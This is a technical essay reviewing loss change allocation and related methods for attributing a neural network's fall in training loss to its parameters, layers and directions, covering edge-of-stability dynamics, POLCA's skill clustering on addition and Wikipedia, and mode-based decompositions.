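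In the reviews published with the paper, a NeurIPS 2019 reviewer proposed testing the labels "help" and "hurt" on real networks by undoing a training step and repeating it while moving only the parameters that had helped. If the labels could be taken at face value, training should then go at least as well as before. The published paper doesn't include this test. The same reviewer called the labels "myopic", since a movement that raises the loss now may make a larger fall possible later. Lan and colleagues can take a longer view by summing credits over time.

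### Learning peaks in different layers

Credits also show when each layer learns. For each layer, Lan and colleagues found the steps at which its movement lowered the loss more than at either neighboring step, and kept the 20 largest of these peaks. In the FC network, 12 of the 20 fell on the same step in all three layers. When they repeated the analysis with a separate loss for each digit, an average of 9.4 peaks lined up. The average dropped to 0.4 when they randomly shifted each layer's peaks by up to two steps in either direction.

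The alignment was weaker in ResNet-20, which has many more layers. At least half of its layers peaked together for the same class at an average of 5.8 of the first 400 steps.

The random shifts make coincidence an unlikely explanation for the synchronised peaks, but the peaks don't show that the layers were building a feature together. Backpropagation computes the slopes by working backwards through every layer from the same output errors, so if the network is getting many sevens wrong, the slopes for sevens can become steep in all layers at once. The measurements partly fit this account, since the slopes did peak together across layers. The weight movements also peaked together, but usually not on the same steps as the credits. Lan and colleagues conclude that the synchronisation comes from slopes and movements combined.

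### Neurons that specialise in a digit

The credits for separate classes are the evidence most relevant to features. Lan and colleagues found that weights leading into the same neuron tended to gain credit at similar times, which makes the neuron a natural unit to examine. For each neuron, they added up how much its weights had lowered the loss on each class. They identified neurons for which one, two or three classes accounted for more than 80% of the total reduction.

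For example, one neuron in the first layer of the FC network concentrated on zeros, and another on zeros and eights. Each has 784 incoming weights, one per image pixel, so the weights' credits can be arranged as a picture. These pictures had a visible pattern, but pictures of the weights themselves did not.

This suggests that credit can show what a neuron learned when its final weights look like noise. But the comparison favours credit. The slope of a first-layer weight is the brightness of its pixel multiplied by the error signal reaching the neuron, averaged over the images. A weight whose pixel is always black gets no credit, while weights in the area where zeros are drawn can get a lot. The map is therefore likely to show some trace of the digit's shape even if the neuron has no special role. The final weights still contain their random starting values. A picture of how far each weight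 moved from its starting value would have been a fairer comparison, because it removes that randomness without using the slopes.

The 80% criterion also leaves out classes on which a neuron raised the loss. A neuron whose movement lowered the loss on zeros and raised it on the other nine digits would count as a specialist, because all of its help would have gone to zeros. Such a neuron might only have made the network more likely to answer "zero" to any image.

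Lan and colleagues did not remove these neurons to see whether the network could still recognise zeros and eights. They mention pruning weights by credit as future work.

Ablation has found specialised neurons in small image classifiers. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to 94.6% accuracy, then removed one unit at a time. Removing unit 19 of the first layer lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, mostly through errors on ones. Removing unit 12 lowered it by 44.5 points, with drops of more than 80 points on ones, fours, sevens and nines. For four of the layer's 20 units, removal hardly changed accuracy. The units that mattered most tended to be those whose incoming weights had moved furthest from their random initial distribution. This gives some support for using training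 to judge a unit's importance, but Meyes and colleagues measured how the weights had changed, not how much those changes lowered the loss.

A proper test of the credited neurons would have to measure accuracy on each class separately and remove neurons in groups. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit from a larger image classifier barely changed its overall accuracy but sharply reduced accuracy on a few classes. Removing the ten most informative units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. In the smaller network, Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

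Comparing neurons from different layers could also mislead. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed neurons from MNIST classifiers in order of how selectively they responded to particular classes. Across the whole network, selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network needed each neuron. Within a single layer, more selective neurons tended to matter more, at least in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Selectivity rises from layer to layer, so a ranking across the whole network partly ranks the layers. A ranking by how narrowly credit is concentrated might have the same flaw.

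Even a neuron that did specialise may no longer matter by the end of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-20, as it learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Class-selective neurons appeared throughout the network during the first passes through the data, then became less selective in all but the last group of layers. Removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle layers generally did more damage early in training than later. In the trained network, removing them did less damage than removing random neurons.

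The early selectivity was still useful for learning. When Ranadive and colleagues suppressed it from the start, the network was significantly less accurate after training, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. They measured how neurons responded to images and did not compute credit. But LCA adds up credit over all of training, and most of the loss falls early, so it could easily give high totals to neurons that were class-selective early on but that hardly affect the finished network's output.

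### Comparison with Fisher information

Lan and colleagues argue that credit depends less on how a network is parameterised than Fisher information does. Suppose we double all the weights and biases leading into a layer of ReLU units and halve the weights leading out of it. The network still computes the same function, but the change halves the slopes of the first set of parameters and doubles those of the second. Fisher information averages squared slopes, so it falls to a quarter for the first set and quadruples for the second.

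Credit stays the same if we rewrite the recorded training path in the new units, as it does whenever single parameters are rescaled, but it changes if we train the rescaled network instead. The slope for the first set of weights is half as steep, so plain gradient descent takes a step half as long, whereas following the old path would require a step twice as long. To a first approximation, the first set's credit for that step falls to a quarter and the second set's quadruples, the same factors by which Fisher information changes. The advantage that Lan and colleagues describe therefore applies to one recorded run and does not ensure that credits from two differently scaled networks are comparable.

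Their other two arguments are stronger. Unlike credits, Fisher information doesn't add up to the change in loss, and because it is never negative, it can't show that a parameter's movement raised the loss. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for a fuller comparison and found the researchers' reply convincing, but still wanted evidence that the method identifies the right neurons.

### Translation and language models

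Computing the gradient of a whole translation dataset at every step would take too long. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimated it from a fresh mini-batch and averaged the results over every 15 updates. This only doubled the training time. As in Benzing's unbiased version of Synaptic Intelligence, the fresh batch keeps noise from inflating the credits.

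The shortcut was checked on 10,000 sentences, few enough to compute the full gradient. The shortcut and the full gradient ranked the parts of the network in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.905, which means they agreed on about 95% of pairs. But the paper's formula uses only the slope at the start of each step, and that estimate was off by 75% or more in every image network. The check covers the error from sampling but not the error from curvature, so the rankings are more believable than the amounts.

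The networks were transformers with an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation. The first and last layers of the encoder and the last layer of the decoder received the most credit. The word embeddings received very little, and most of it went to frequent words. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this explains why rare words are hard to translate. But frequent words would get more credit in any case, because they make up most of the text on which the loss is measured.

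Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions*, extended the comparison to three kinds of 12-layer transformer: one trained to translate, one to predict the next word (causal language modelling), and one to fill in hidden words (masked language modelling). In all three, the feed-forward layers received much more credit than the attention layers, and their credit was highest in the last layers. The pattern across layers depended mainly on the task and changed little with the language or the amount of training data.

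Some of the difference between feed-forward and attention layers comes from size, since each feed-forward matrix had four times as many weights as an attention matrix. Zhou and colleagues had already found that size explained most of the differences between layers in the two MNIST networks. The amounts are also hard to interpret. Individual matrices have total credits in the millions, but a model that guesses evenly among 32,000 word pieces starts with a loss of only about 10 nats per piece, so the totals can't be changes in the average loss per piece. The paper doesn't report how closely the totals match the actual fall in loss.

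Vázquez and colleagues also counted the steps at which a whole group of parameters raised the loss. In the next-word model, this never happened after step 1,072. In the model that filled in hidden words, it happened 2,055 times for the query weights alone, and some group was still raising the loss at step 59,727. Summed over training, however, every layer in all three models lowered the loss, whereas in some of the image classifiers whole layers raised it.

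## Why whole layers can appear to hurt training

Lan and colleagues added up the credit for each layer over all of training in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD. Over ten runs, the first and last layers had positive total credit, meaning that their movement raised the loss, while every layer in between lowered it. Each layer's total differed significantly from zero (p < 0.0001). The first layer helped for a few hundred steps and then hurt more and more.

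This couldn't happen under gradient flow, the idealised limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, because each weight would always move against its own slope and so never get positive credit. When a layer hurts training, its positive credit must come from the ways real training differs from gradient flow, such as finite steps, mini-batch noise and momentum.

The pattern varied with the network and the optimiser:

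| Network and data | Optimiser | Layers with positive total credit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | SGD | First and last |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Adam | First; less consistently, the last two |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | SGD | Last |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | Adam | None |
| FC and LeNet, MNIST | SGD | None |

The last layer also hurt training in a ResNet trained on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 images alone don't explain the effect. Several layers hurt training in two plain convolutional networks, one with five layers and one with nine.

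### Freezing and slowing layers

Lan and colleagues found that freezing the ResNet's first layer, whose movement raised the loss, did not improve the final loss. Freezing it at its random starting values reduced its credit to zero, but the other layers, especially the next two, then lowered the loss by less. Freezing it later, when its running total was at its lowest, kept its credit negative but still brought no improvement. Training it at a tenth of the normal learning rate hardly changed any layer's credit.

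Freezing the last layer did improve both the training loss and the test loss over ten runs (p < 0.001). The neighbouring layers again helped less, but not by enough to cancel the gain. Cutting the last layer's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 had a similar effect. In AllCNN, however, freezing the last layer made the final loss worse, even though that layer also had positive credit. Positive credit can therefore help identify layers to try freezing, but finding out whether freezing them helps requires retraining the network.

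### The phase-lag hypothesis

Overshooting within steps is a possible cause of the last layer's harm to training. Lan and colleagues argued that noise and the learning rate couldn't explain this harm, because a mini-batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, so a step against it should lower the loss on average. But their argument uses only the slope at the start of a step, and estimates from that slope greatly overstated the fall in loss in this network.

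Their own explanation was that the last layer oscillates slightly behind the others. As a weight swings across a valley in the loss, the movement of the other weights changes the valley's shape. If the others adjust first, the slope the late weight climbed may have flattened by the time it comes back down. Its descent then lowers the loss by less than its climb raised it.

The researchers tested this by changing the last layer's momentum. With a momentum of n/(n + 1), each step uses gradients that are n steps old on average, so a momentum of 0.9 gives an average age of nine steps. They lowered this age from 9 to 0 in the last layer and left it at 9 everywhere else. The last layer went from hurting training to helping it a great deal, and its credit changed almost linearly with the age. As the last layer helped more, the other layers helped less, and its neighbours eventually had positive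 credit, which means they hurt training.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but momentum also affects the size of the steps. In its usual form, a momentum of β multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − β), which here equals n + 1. Lowering the age of the gradients therefore also lowers the effective learning rate linearly, and the paper mentions no adjustment to separate the two effects. The run with the lower learning rate is a partial check, because it also cut the last layer's effective learning rate tenfold but kept the average age at 9. Its credits were similar to those with the last layer frozen, so smaller steps may explain why the layer stopped hurting, but they don't explain why it helped so much when its gradients were fresh.

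Two weights are enough to show how a lag can shift credit. Let the loss be L = ½(x² + y²) + ½xy, and let the weights follow x = cos t and y = cos(t − 0.2), so that y repeats the movement of x about 3% of a cycle later. After a full cycle, both weights are back where they started and the loss is unchanged. The credit of x is

Cₓ = ∫ (x + ½y) dx = −½π sin 0.2 ≈ −0.31

and the same calculation for y gives +0.31. Every further cycle adds the same amounts, so x appears to help and y to hurt while the loss makes no progress. On a graph of y against x, the path is a thin ellipse with an area of π sin 0.2. The credit transferred is this area multiplied by the mixed derivative, ½, as in the earlier comparison of routes.

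If the last term of the loss were −½xy, the same movement would give the lagging weight negative credit. But oscillations tend to follow the direction in which the loss curves most. With −½xy, the loss curves most when x and y move in opposite directions, so the lagging weight again gets positive credit.

The lag needn't be long. The ResNet's weights reversed direction often enough that a full cycle took about 13 steps, so a lag of 3% of a cycle would be less than half a step. The example shows that a lag can make a layer appear to hurt training, but not that this happened in the ResNet. Lan and colleagues didn't directly measure the timing of each layer's oscillations. They found that the first and last layers oscillated more than their neighbours, but treated this only as a correlation.

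### Credit from rescaling

Credit can also shift between layers without any oscillation. Suppose that the loss depends on two weights only through their product, p = uv, with L = ½(p − 2)². Starting from p = 1, double u gradually while halving v, so that p stays at 1. The output and the loss never change. But the slope for u is (p − 2)v = −v, and v = 1/u, so the credit of u is

C_u = −∫ du/u = −ln 2 ≈ −0.69

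and the credit of v is +0.69. Both are larger in size than 0.5, which is all the loss that was left to remove. Every ReLU unit allows the same exchange between its incoming and outgoing weights. If many units drifted this way, one layer would appear to help and the next to hurt, although the network had learned nothing.

Gradient flow doesn't drift like this. The slopes for u and v are (p − 2)v and (p − 2)u, so u² and v² change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. Doubling u while halving v would change that difference. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives such conservation laws from a network's symmetries, the changes to its weights that leave the loss the same. For a ReLU unit, the conserved quantity is the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. Mini-batch noise doesn't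 directly break this law, because the gradient of every batch satisfies the same constraint.

Finite steps break the conservation of u² − v². One step of plain gradient descent multiplies this difference by 1 − η²(p − 2)², where η is the learning rate. With u = 2, v = ½ and η = 0.1, the difference falls from 3.75 to about 3.71. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, makes the difference fall exponentially. Once the gradient and the decay nearly balance, the larger weight keeps shrinking and the smaller one grows while their product stays almost constant, much as in the example. Kunin and colleagues' formulas for finite steps and weight decay closely matched measurements from VGG-16, a large image classifier.

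Momentum also allows drift, because weights keep moving in directions set by earlier gradients. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) prove in *Keep the Momentum* that under momentum, any conserved quantities depend on time and ReLU networks have none.

Adam gives each weight its own step size. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that the balance between two layers is guaranteed to stay constant only if all their weights share the same scaling. For a single product uv, *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) finds that a simplified, continuous version of Adam conserves |u| − |v| instead of u² − v², but its numerical search found no conservation law for larger two-layer linear networks. Adam's scaling alone can't make a weight hurt training, since each weight would still move against its slope, but it changes how credit is shared. At u = 2 and v = ½, gradient flow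 gives u about 6% of the credit at that moment, while steps of equal size give it 20%.

Lan and colleagues used no weight decay, so in their SGD runs only finite steps and momentum could have caused this drift. Batch normalisation in the ResNet, which standardises the inputs to units, also limits it. Stretching all the weights that feed a normalised unit doesn't change its output, so the gradient is perpendicular to those weights, as Kunin and colleagues show. Together, those weights therefore get zero credit for the stretching, although some credit may shift among them. Lan and colleagues didn't track the balance between layers, so the size of the effect in their networks is unknown.

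### The edge of stability

Later research on gradient descent helps explain why oscillations persist. On the parabola ½Sx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If the curvature S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when networks are trained on their full dataset, their sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rises to about 2/η and hovers there, but training does not diverge. The weights bounce from side to side across a valley, and the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run.

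Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain what keeps the sharpness near the limit, building on earlier work by Damian and others. Suppose that the weights are displaced by a distance x from the centre of the valley, along its sharpest direction e. The gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSe + ½x²∇S

where L and S are the loss and sharpness at the centre. The middle term changes sign with each bounce and averages out. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative, so the bouncing steadily pushes the weights towards regions of lower sharpness. When only one direction is oscillating, the average path follows

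dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average squared size of the bounces. While the loss gradient is pushing the sharpness up, only one value of σ² holds it at 2/η. Cohen and colleagues call this smoothed path the central flow. In their experiments it stayed close to gradient descent over long stretches of training, while gradient flow drifted away. Its loss never rises. The loss on the actual path is higher because the weights are on the valley's walls instead of its floor.

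The bouncing can itself cause rescaling. For L = ½(uv − 2)², the sharpness on the valley floor is u² + v², which is lowest when u and v are equal in size. Each bounce reduces the difference between u² and v², moving the weights to a less sharp part of the valley. *Rod Flow* (2026) shows the same behaviour for another loss that depends only on a product. Gradient descent bounces until the sharpness falls to 2/η, while gradient flow settles in a minimum regardless of its sharpness.

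Cohen and colleagues derived central flows for gradient descent and for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extended them to momentum and the full Adam, and tested them on three small image networks. With plain gradient descent, the central flow stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the oscillations than gradient flow did. In a longer run, its error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the edge of stability, but it was still a much better approximation than gradient flow.

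In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) derives the central flow, though not rigorously, by separating three timescales. The weights bounce from one step to the next, the size of the bounces changes more slowly, rising and falling, and the centre drifts more slowly still. The central flow averages over the first two timescales. Rod flow averages over only the first, so it keeps track of the size of the bounces. A related model in *Edge Flow* (2026) also keeps track of it. In that model, the size of the bounces lags behind the sharpness, which is a delay between those two quantities and not between layers.

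These models describe training on the full dataset, but Lan and colleagues used mini-batches. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) trained simple image classifiers with mini-batches and momentum, which is the closest match to Lan and colleagues' SGD runs. They measured curvature along the gradient of each batch and found that its average levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. When they raised the learning rate slightly partway through training, the loss spiked, as expected if training was already at the edge of instability. It is therefore plausible that the ResNet trained in a similar state. With its learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, the two curvature levels would be 2 and 38.

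### The jagged path or the smoothed one

Credit along the jagged training path adds up to the actual change in loss, but much of the movement it records is back and forth across the valley. In *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, the training loss stopped falling when each update kept only its component along the sharpest directions. *BSFA* (2025) notes that the loss can still fall when updates leave those directions out. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) gives similar evidence for Adam. Consecutive full-dataset gradients repeatedly pointed in nearly opposite directions, and averaging the weights over time made the loss smoother and often lower. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the central flow is arguably the "true" training process and the actual path is a noisy version of it.

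If the weights go from A to B and straight back, credit isn't distorted, because each weight's credit for the return cancels its credit for the way out. Credit shifts between weights when they return by a different route and the path encloses some area, as the ellipse does. Momentum makes such loops more likely. Regis and Chewi show that with a momentum of 0.9, sharp directions are just below the stability limit much of the time. There, each direction oscillates at a rate that depends on its curvature, so different directions can drift out of phase.

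The smoothed path leaves out these fast loops, but weights can still hurt training along it, because the central flow removes the part of the movement that would raise the sharpness. Suppose two weights have slopes of 1 and 3, and lowering either weight raises the sharpness equally fast. With η = 1, gradient flow would move them at −1 and −3. Removing the part that raises the sharpness, which is −2 for each weight, leaves +1 and −1. The loss still falls, at a rate of 2 instead of 10, but the first weight now moves up its slope, so it gets positive credit.

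This is another possible explanation for the hurting layers, and computing the ResNet's credits along both paths could help distinguish it from phase lag. If the last layer hurts because it lags within each oscillation, its positive credit should disappear on the smoothed path. If it hurts because its movement limits the sharpness, the positive credit should remain.

The jagged path is the right one for explaining why the loss rose or fell at a particular step, but the smoothed path is better for finding the weights behind a lasting feature, because it leaves out movements that the next few steps undo. There is no central flow yet for mini-batch training, but a researcher could approximate one by averaging the weights over a few dozen steps at a time and integrating the gradient between successive averages. The credits would then add up to the change in the averaged network's loss, though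 they would still include any credit that slow rescaling had moved from one layer to another.

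## Arithmetic and English skills: credit by direction and by example

LCA can measure how much each parameter helped with one class of images, but a researcher has to choose the class first. Language has no agreed list of skills, and predicting a single word may take several of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues tried to infer the skills from the credits. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), computes credit separately for each example and divides it among chosen directions in parameter space instead of single parameters. If the loss on several examples falls at the same time and along the same direction, those examples may depend on the same skill.

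### Credit for one token along one direction

In a language model, each example is a token, the word, piece of a word or digit that the model has to predict. A direction is a list of fixed proportions in which many parameters change together. Let g be the slope of a token's loss along a direction at one checkpoint, and d the distance the weights move along that direction before the next checkpoint. The token's credit for that direction is

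C = g d + ½ h d²

where h is the curvature of the token's loss along the direction. The first term is the simple estimate from the starting slope. The second corrects for the change in slope along the way, which could be large because the researchers deliberately chose directions with high curvature.

Suppose the weights move 0.1 along a direction while the slope for one token changes from −2 to −1. The curvature is 1/0.1 = 10, so the first-order term is −0.2, the second-order term is +0.05, and the credit is their sum, −0.15. This equals the distance times the average of the two slopes.

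Computing h separately for every token would take too long, so POLCA takes the curvature of the loss on the whole dataset and scales it by how much the token's slope changed compared with the dataset's slope. If the dataset's slope changes as its curvature predicts, the credit is again the distance multiplied by the average of the token's two slopes, which is a coarser version of LCA's three-slope formula. The first term alone, without this correction, gave almost equally good results.

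Credits along a full set of perpendicular directions would add up to the total change in the token's loss, apart from numerical error. POLCA uses only a few dozen directions in a space with millions of dimensions, so its credits cover only the part of the change from movement along those directions. The paper doesn't report how large that part is.

### Choosing the directions

POLCA takes its directions from the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, along which the loss curves most. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient of an image classifier soon lies mostly in the space spanned by a few of these eigenvectors, about as many as there are classes. This suggested that learning might happen mainly in that small space.

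At each checkpoint, the program finds the direction of greatest curvature among those perpendicular to every direction already on its list, and adds it to the list. For the average loss at that checkpoint, the new direction has no mixed second derivative with any other direction perpendicular to the list, which limits one source of the path dependence seen with single weights. But the new direction can still interact with earlier ones, and the losses on individual tokens have their own mixed derivatives.

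High curvature is also a doubtful sign of learning. When researchers restricted training to the sharpest directions, the loss stopped falling. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* argues that these directions explain changes in sharpness during training better than they explain the fall in loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues accept that the very sharpest directions probably reflect oscillation, but they expect directions added to the list later to include more lasting movement. They also discard every direction along which the average loss rose over all of training.

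This filter can't remove all the oscillation. In the earlier example of two weights circling out of phase, it would remove the lagging weight, whose credit was positive, but keep the leading one.

### Hidden breakthroughs

Adding up a token's credits along one direction gives a curve over training, which the paper calls the token's projected loss. The researchers drop the tokens whose projected loss rises, then group the remaining curves with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated curves as outliers. They cluster the curves for each direction separately, so a token that needs several skills can belong to several groups.

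Skills may appear suddenly even when the overall loss falls smoothly, because an average over many sudden drops at different times looks gradual. To date the breakthrough in a curve f, the researchers find the training step t at which

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. This compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ steps. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average date for its tokens falls after the ordinary loss curve has flattened out.

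Despite its name, the definition doesn't require a sudden change. It picks the step where this quantity is largest, which is the curve's sharpest bend, and every curve has such a step, even a slow decline with a little noise. On a falling curve, this step is where the fall levels off, although the paper describes it as the start of the breakthrough. The start of the fall and the point where it levels off are close together when the drop is abrupt, but can be far apart when it is gradual.

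### Three-digit addition

The researchers first tested POLCA on addition, where they knew which skills to look for. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers and write each answer with four digits. In 347 + 285 = 0632, the ones digits add up to 12, so the model has to carry a 1 into the tens place. With that 1, the tens digits add up to 13, so the model has to carry another 1 into the hundreds place.

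Training lasted 10,000 steps, and the program added one direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. The researchers tracked the credits of 5,000 answer digits from 1,250 validation sums. For each direction they kept, they removed an average of 2,361 digits because movement along that direction had raised the loss on those digits.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by place, since the model learns the places at different times, but didn't separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. One POLCA cluster for the first direction picked out the thousands digit, and 90% of the digits in a cluster for the second direction needed a carry.

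The table compares the purest carry cluster that each method found. Purity is the fraction of a cluster's digits that needed a carry, and recall is the fraction of all carry digits, excluding the algorithm's outliers, that the cluster contained. The comparison covers only clusters whose carries were mostly into the tens or hundreds place, because a carry into the thousands place just means the answer starts with 1. The last column gives the percentage of all clusters that had a breakthrough after step 1,000, where the average loss levels off.

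| Curves | Directions | Highest purity | Recall | Late breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | None | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| LCA | 50 single parameters | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| Squared slope | Hessian | 0.664 | 0.947 | 28.4% |
| POLCA, first term only | Hessian | 0.948 | 0.767 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | Hessian | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| POLCA | Hessian, checkpoints shuffled | 0.856 | 0.699 | 30.4% |
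| POLCA | Random | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |

If the numbers are drawn at random, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits need a carry. The score of 0.514 from ordinary loss curves is therefore little better than chance, while POLCA's best cluster consisted almost entirely of carries.

### Where the purity comes from

Random directions reached a purity of 0.902, so high curvature isn't necessary for finding carries. Over any one interval, the weights move the same distance along a direction for every token, so to a first approximation the tokens' credits differ only because their slopes do. Tokens with similar gradients have similar slopes along almost any direction, including a random one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that carry digits have something in common in their gradients, but not that any particular direction is where the network learned to carry.

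The squared slopes, a form of Fisher information, used the same Hessian directions as POLCA but ignored how far the weights moved, and their best purity was only 0.664. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since squaring also discards the sign of the slope. But together with the results for random directions, it suggests that the purity came mainly from computing credit for each token. The late breakthroughs came mainly from the Hessian directions, as Kangaslahti and colleagues also suspect. They appeared in 28% of clusters for squared slopes along those directions, compared with 3% for POLCA along random ones.

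Small differences in purity probably mean little. When the researchers built the basis from the same checkpoints in a random order, purity fell to 0.856, below the result for random directions. Each figure is also the highest purity among many clusters, and the paper gives no range over repeated training runs. A method that clusters the data once for each of dozens of directions has more chances to find a pure cluster than one that clusters the ordinary loss once. But POLCA found more than one high-purity cluster, as its next two reached 0.946 and 0.903.

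The comparison with LCA is weaker than it looks because it uses only the 50 parameters with the largest values at the end of training. Computing a separate curve for each of the 9 million parameters and every digit would have been impractical. But a weight can end up large because it started large, even if it contributed little to learning. The 50 parameters with the most credit would have made a stronger baseline. The experiment therefore doesn't show that single parameters are a worse basis than directions in general.

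The researchers also chose the clustering settings that worked best on the addition task, and chose the Hessian basis over several others for the same reason. The purity of 0.973 is therefore probably optimistic. Using the same settings on a second task with known skills would have given a fairer estimate.

### English text

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a three-layer transformer with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed its loss on 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and removed four along which the average loss had risen. For each of the remaining 26, they also removed the tokens whose own loss had risen along that direction, on average more than half of them.

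There were no reference labels this time, so a program labelled each cluster by grammar. It tagged the target token and the three tokens before it with their parts of speech. At each of the four positions, it looked for the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster, and kept the label if one or two tags were enough. For example, if more than 70% of a cluster's tokens came straight after a punctuation mark, that was its label. The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the ten most typical contexts in each cluster.

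Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". The same direction also had a cluster of similar phrases that weren't appositives, such as items in a list. When movement along this direction made the model better at one kind of phrase, it made the model worse at the other, although the improvements were generally larger. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only a simpler skill, continuing nouns made of several tokens, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

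The figure of 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret because the paper reports no baseline from random directions or random groups of tokens on Wikipedia. Each direction can have several clusters, and a pattern at one of the four positions is enough for a label. A few parts of speech make up most English text, so some groups would probably pass this test by chance. The opposing clusters are more persuasive than the count because they separate phrases that look alike but have different grammatical roles.

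### From groups of examples to mechanisms

POLCA groups tokens by when their loss fell and by the direction of movement that lowered it. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that this can locate a breakthrough in the weights and identify the mechanism behind it, but they did no ablation. A direct test would be to undo the finished network's total movement along the direction linked to carrying. If that direction implements carrying, the network should then get carries wrong but still get most other digits right.

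*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) shows why such a test matters. It examined models' internal representations and found features that formed before the task loss began to fall. These features represented intermediate steps of the computation, and ablating individual ones showed that the models needed them. Since such a feature doesn't lower the loss by itself, the movement that builds it may get little credit, like the weight that moves first in the two-weight network. POLCA would then date the skill to the later change that made the feature useful, and credit the direction of that change.

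A sudden drop in a cluster's loss may also involve more than one computation. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) object that one can't tell from a task-level transition whether a model has learned a single reusable computation or partly learned several. They trained a small transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". For every predicted word and every layer, they estimated how much a step down the full training gradient would lower the loss. They then approximated these credits as a sum of patterns, each with a set of predictions and a curve showing when those predictions improved.

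This produced 13 patterns, which became the units of a smaller model. The model learned to switch on each unit for the relevant predictions, and the units could pass messages to one another. It had 36% as many parameters as the transformer and predicted the same word as the transformer 85% of the time. Deleting the messages between units made its predictions much worse.

Building a working model tests the proposed parts more strictly than labelling clusters does, because the parts have to produce the right words together. But Minniti and colleagues made the deletions in the smaller model, which could reach the same answers as the original transformer in a different way. They acknowledge that they still need to check whether interventions on the smaller model reflect the transformer's mechanisms.

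### Directions taken from the training updates

Kangaslahti and colleagues call the ideal basis an open question. Each of their directions may combine several concepts, and they suggest that another basis could be built to favour long-term movement. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) derives the directions from the movement.

The method records how the weights change between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction that accounts for the most total squared movement, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Honarvar calls these directions modes. Together they reproduce every recorded change in the weights exactly.

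The path integral in this method divides the change in the network's outputs instead of the change in loss. With only the K leading modes, the estimated change in the output for an input x is

Δf_K(x) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ J(x, θᵢ + cΔθᵢ) Π_K Δθᵢ dc

Here θᵢ is the list of weights at checkpoint i, and Δθᵢ is the change from there to the next checkpoint. Π_K keeps only the part of that change along the K modes, and J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The integral follows a straight line between each checkpoint and the next. If it includes every mode, it gives the whole change in output, so a researcher can check how much of the network's learning a few modes account for. POLCA's experiments leave this unknown.

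In a network that compresses and reconstructs small photographs, 50 modes contained 44% of the squared movement of the weights. These modes reproduced the change in the network's output on new images with an R² of 0.912, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average. As a control, Honarvar shuffled the modes' entries within each parameter block, such as a weight matrix, and randomly flipped their signs. The R² fell to −0.909, so the result depended on which parameters moved together, not just on how far each block moved.

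The second large test used 51 public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. These checkpoints gave 50 modes. The 20 modes with the largest effect on the outputs for a separate set of texts reproduced the change in the model's scores for possible next tokens with an R² of 0.967. But the reconstruction's highest-scoring token differed from the trained model's in all 128 test contexts. R² measures the fit across all 50,304 scores in each context, and small errors in those scores can change which one is highest.

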